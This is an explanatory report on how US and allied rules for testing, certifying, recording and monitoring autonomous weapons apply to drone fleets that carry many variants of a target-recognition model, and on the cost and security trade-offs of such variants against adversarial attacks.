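The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on January 25, 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, so it would apply to a drone that selects what to strike but not to an unarmed scout. If a weapon changes after its operational tests, including through machine learning, the directive requires further testing. This includes a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check that the change has not weakened a critical safety feature. The National Academies committee notes that the Pentagon's director of operational testing must judge whether weapons under the office's oversight have met test standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action".

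These rules treat a weapon as one system that changes over time, and they don't specify how to count eight variants fielded together. On a strict reading, each variant is a change that needs its own regression test. The rules are hard to apply on any reading to Song and colleagues' vehicles, which make their own models after delivery, because those models can't be tested beforehand. The army could test only the process that makes the models, for instance by making several hundred on the ground and counting how many fall short.

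The directive may soon change. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies report that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

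Congress may turn some of the requirements into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing. The annual defense bill had not passed by November 17, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish the bill before January 3, 2027, it will have to start again.

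The Pentagon has moved to reduce repeated testing of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also use test results that another service or agency has already cleared, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The memo doesn't cover attack or surveillance drones. Under a similar rule for recognition models, eight variants might need only one safety review. But variants are built to have different blind spots, so reviewers would have to decide whether those differences create a new risk.

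Allied rules are more general. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, compares the US directive with the British and NATO approaches. Britain's rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for testing throughout a system's life and leave certification to NATO or national procedures. The principles don't specify how many trials to run or how much a model can change before it counts as a new one.

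### Records and monitoring

Once variants are in service, the army needs to record which drone carried which model on which date, and to keep each model's training data, secret key and test results. Each replacement adds another set of records. If the army replaced eight variants every 10 days, it would produce 292 models a year. At 299 trials each, testers would have to complete about 239 trials a day.

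A drone's maintenance file could hold the kind of list that the Pentagon requires from software teams that use AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 8, 2026, these teams have had to keep "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". The rule covers AI that helps people write and test programs, not recognition models in weapons.

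Good records also create a security risk. If an army keeps a register of the seeds used to make its rewritten copies, an intruder who reaches it gets every variant at once, without having to shoot down any drones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that whoever makes the copies must keep the seeds secret and can discard them once the copies exist, which leaves no seeds to steal. But an army that discards its seeds can't rebuild a lost copy for study, and tracing an attack to its source requires a record of what distinguishes each copy.

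The National Academies committee recommends monitors that check an AI component while it runs and act if its performance degrades. Each variant may need its own monitor settings, because a confidence score that is normal for one model may be unusual for another. The committee also warns that a sensor software update can change the data enough to affect a model. A team running eight variants would have to recheck all of them after a camera update.

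The Pentagon may not have the staff to build, test and maintain many model variants. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were still at an early stage. The group that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February.

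### Uneven accuracy and accident investigations

Separately trained models vary in accuracy. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained the same network ten times on CIFAR-10, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the best and worst of eight such variants will differ by about 3.7 points on average, and some unit will get the worst one. The army could train extra variants and discard the weakest, which would take little extra computing. Copies that share one original vary less. With the better attractors, their standard deviation was 0.2 points, so the best and worst of eight copies would typically differ by about 0.6 points.

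Variants with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and this affects the people who use them. A crew that has learned to distrust its drone's reports of tanks near haystacks may switch to a drone that handles haystacks well but confuses buses with trucks. A warning that one unit passes to another may be wrong for the second unit's variant. Labeling each drone with its variant would help crews, but it would also let an opponent see which variants he has yet to capture.

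After an accident, investigators need the exact model that was on board. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes the inquiry into a Russian drone attack on July 6, 2026, that hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and identified a Jetson Orin computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition to pick out the target. They believed the target was a group of propane tanks.

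An army investigating an error by one of its drones would want to replay the flight through the same model and see whether the error recurs. If every drone carries the same model, any other drone can supply it. With many variants, investigators depend on the wreckage or the records to find the right one. If the drone switches between models at random, they also need a log of which model processed each frame. With Song and colleagues' method, the only copy of the model may have been destroyed with the drone. When investigators find the fault, they have to test every other variant for it, because a correction to one model may not work for the rest.

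### Two comparisons

Ukraine's drone fleet is the closest example of a highly varied fleet in operation, although it consists of different types of drone, not variants kept for security. Bondar and Mande report that Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. A single strike by a small piloted drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander. Bondar and Mande judge that the fleet would be "ungovernable" without Delta, the software that puts reports from drones and other sensors on a common map, keeps drones out of each other's way and helps identify friendly forces.

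Security variants would avoid most of that burden because they can share one airframe, radio, battery and training course. Delta also shows that common software can support many types of equipment, but it does not solve the problem of models that make different mistakes. Soldiers can see which type of drone they have been given, but they cannot tell two variants in identical drones apart until one misidentifies something.

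The time needed to field a retrained model is harder to compare. RAND estimated that developing a fix for an attack would take days to weeks. Hegseth's memo sets a goal of days or weeks for approving tested counter-drone systems to operate and connect to networks. Neither figure measures how long it takes to replace a variant kept for security, and the second is only a target. If development and approval each took two weeks, one after the other, a new model would take four weeks. An army that replaced its models every 10 days would then have about three generations in preparation at once.

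### Cheaper arrangements

The table compares six ways to equip 200 drones, using Zhang, Xu and colleagues' training time and 299 trials for each separately trained model. The last column shows what an opponent gains by extracting the software from one captured drone, not counting attacks that transfer to other models.

| Arrangement | Training time | Trials | What one extraction exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
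| One model for all | 1.1 hours | 299 | All 200 drones |
| Four models trained separately | 4.2 hours | 1,196 | 50 drones |
| Eight models trained separately | 8.4 hours | 2,392 | 25 drones |
| 200 models trained separately | 211 hours | 59,800 | 1 drone |
| One model rewritten 200 ways | 1.1 hours | 299, plus checks on the copies | The original that all 200 share |
| Four models, each rewritten 50 ways | 4.2 hours | 1,196, plus checks on the copies | The original that 50 share |

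Having few variants keeps testing manageable, but an opponent soon collects them all. With four equally common variants, he needs about eight random captures on average. Training a separate model for every drone solves that problem and takes only nine days of computing, but it would require 59,800 flight tests, which nobody is likely to run. This approach is realistic only if the army accepts recorded footage as most of the evidence.

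Making shuffled copies of a few separately trained models may be the best value, as long as opponents can't extract the original models from captured hardware. Under the HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found transfer rates of 34 percent between shuffled copies of the same original and 4.5 percent between shuffled copies of different originals. With four originals and 50 copies of each, an attack built on one captured drone would fool about 12 percent of the others. Without shuffling, it would fool about 29 percent, because it would work on all 49 other drones with the same model. If opponents do extract the original, most of this advantage disappears. The copies were also right on 94.0 percent of ordinary pictures, compared with 96.3 percent for the original network, so they would make about two more mistakes per hundred pictures whether or not anyone attacked.

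Attractors did better in the same test, but they take slightly longer per image, and testers have no equally simple rule for showing when a copy's answer must match the original's.

An army may also get some variety from purchases it makes for other reasons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on Project Agincourt, a US program that would let regional commanders choose their own mix of autonomous systems instead of receiving a uniform set. Drones from competing makers probably carry separately developed models, and the army would test each product anyway. But it has less control over how those models differ. Two makers may have started from the same published network, and the army won't know unless its contracts require disclosure.
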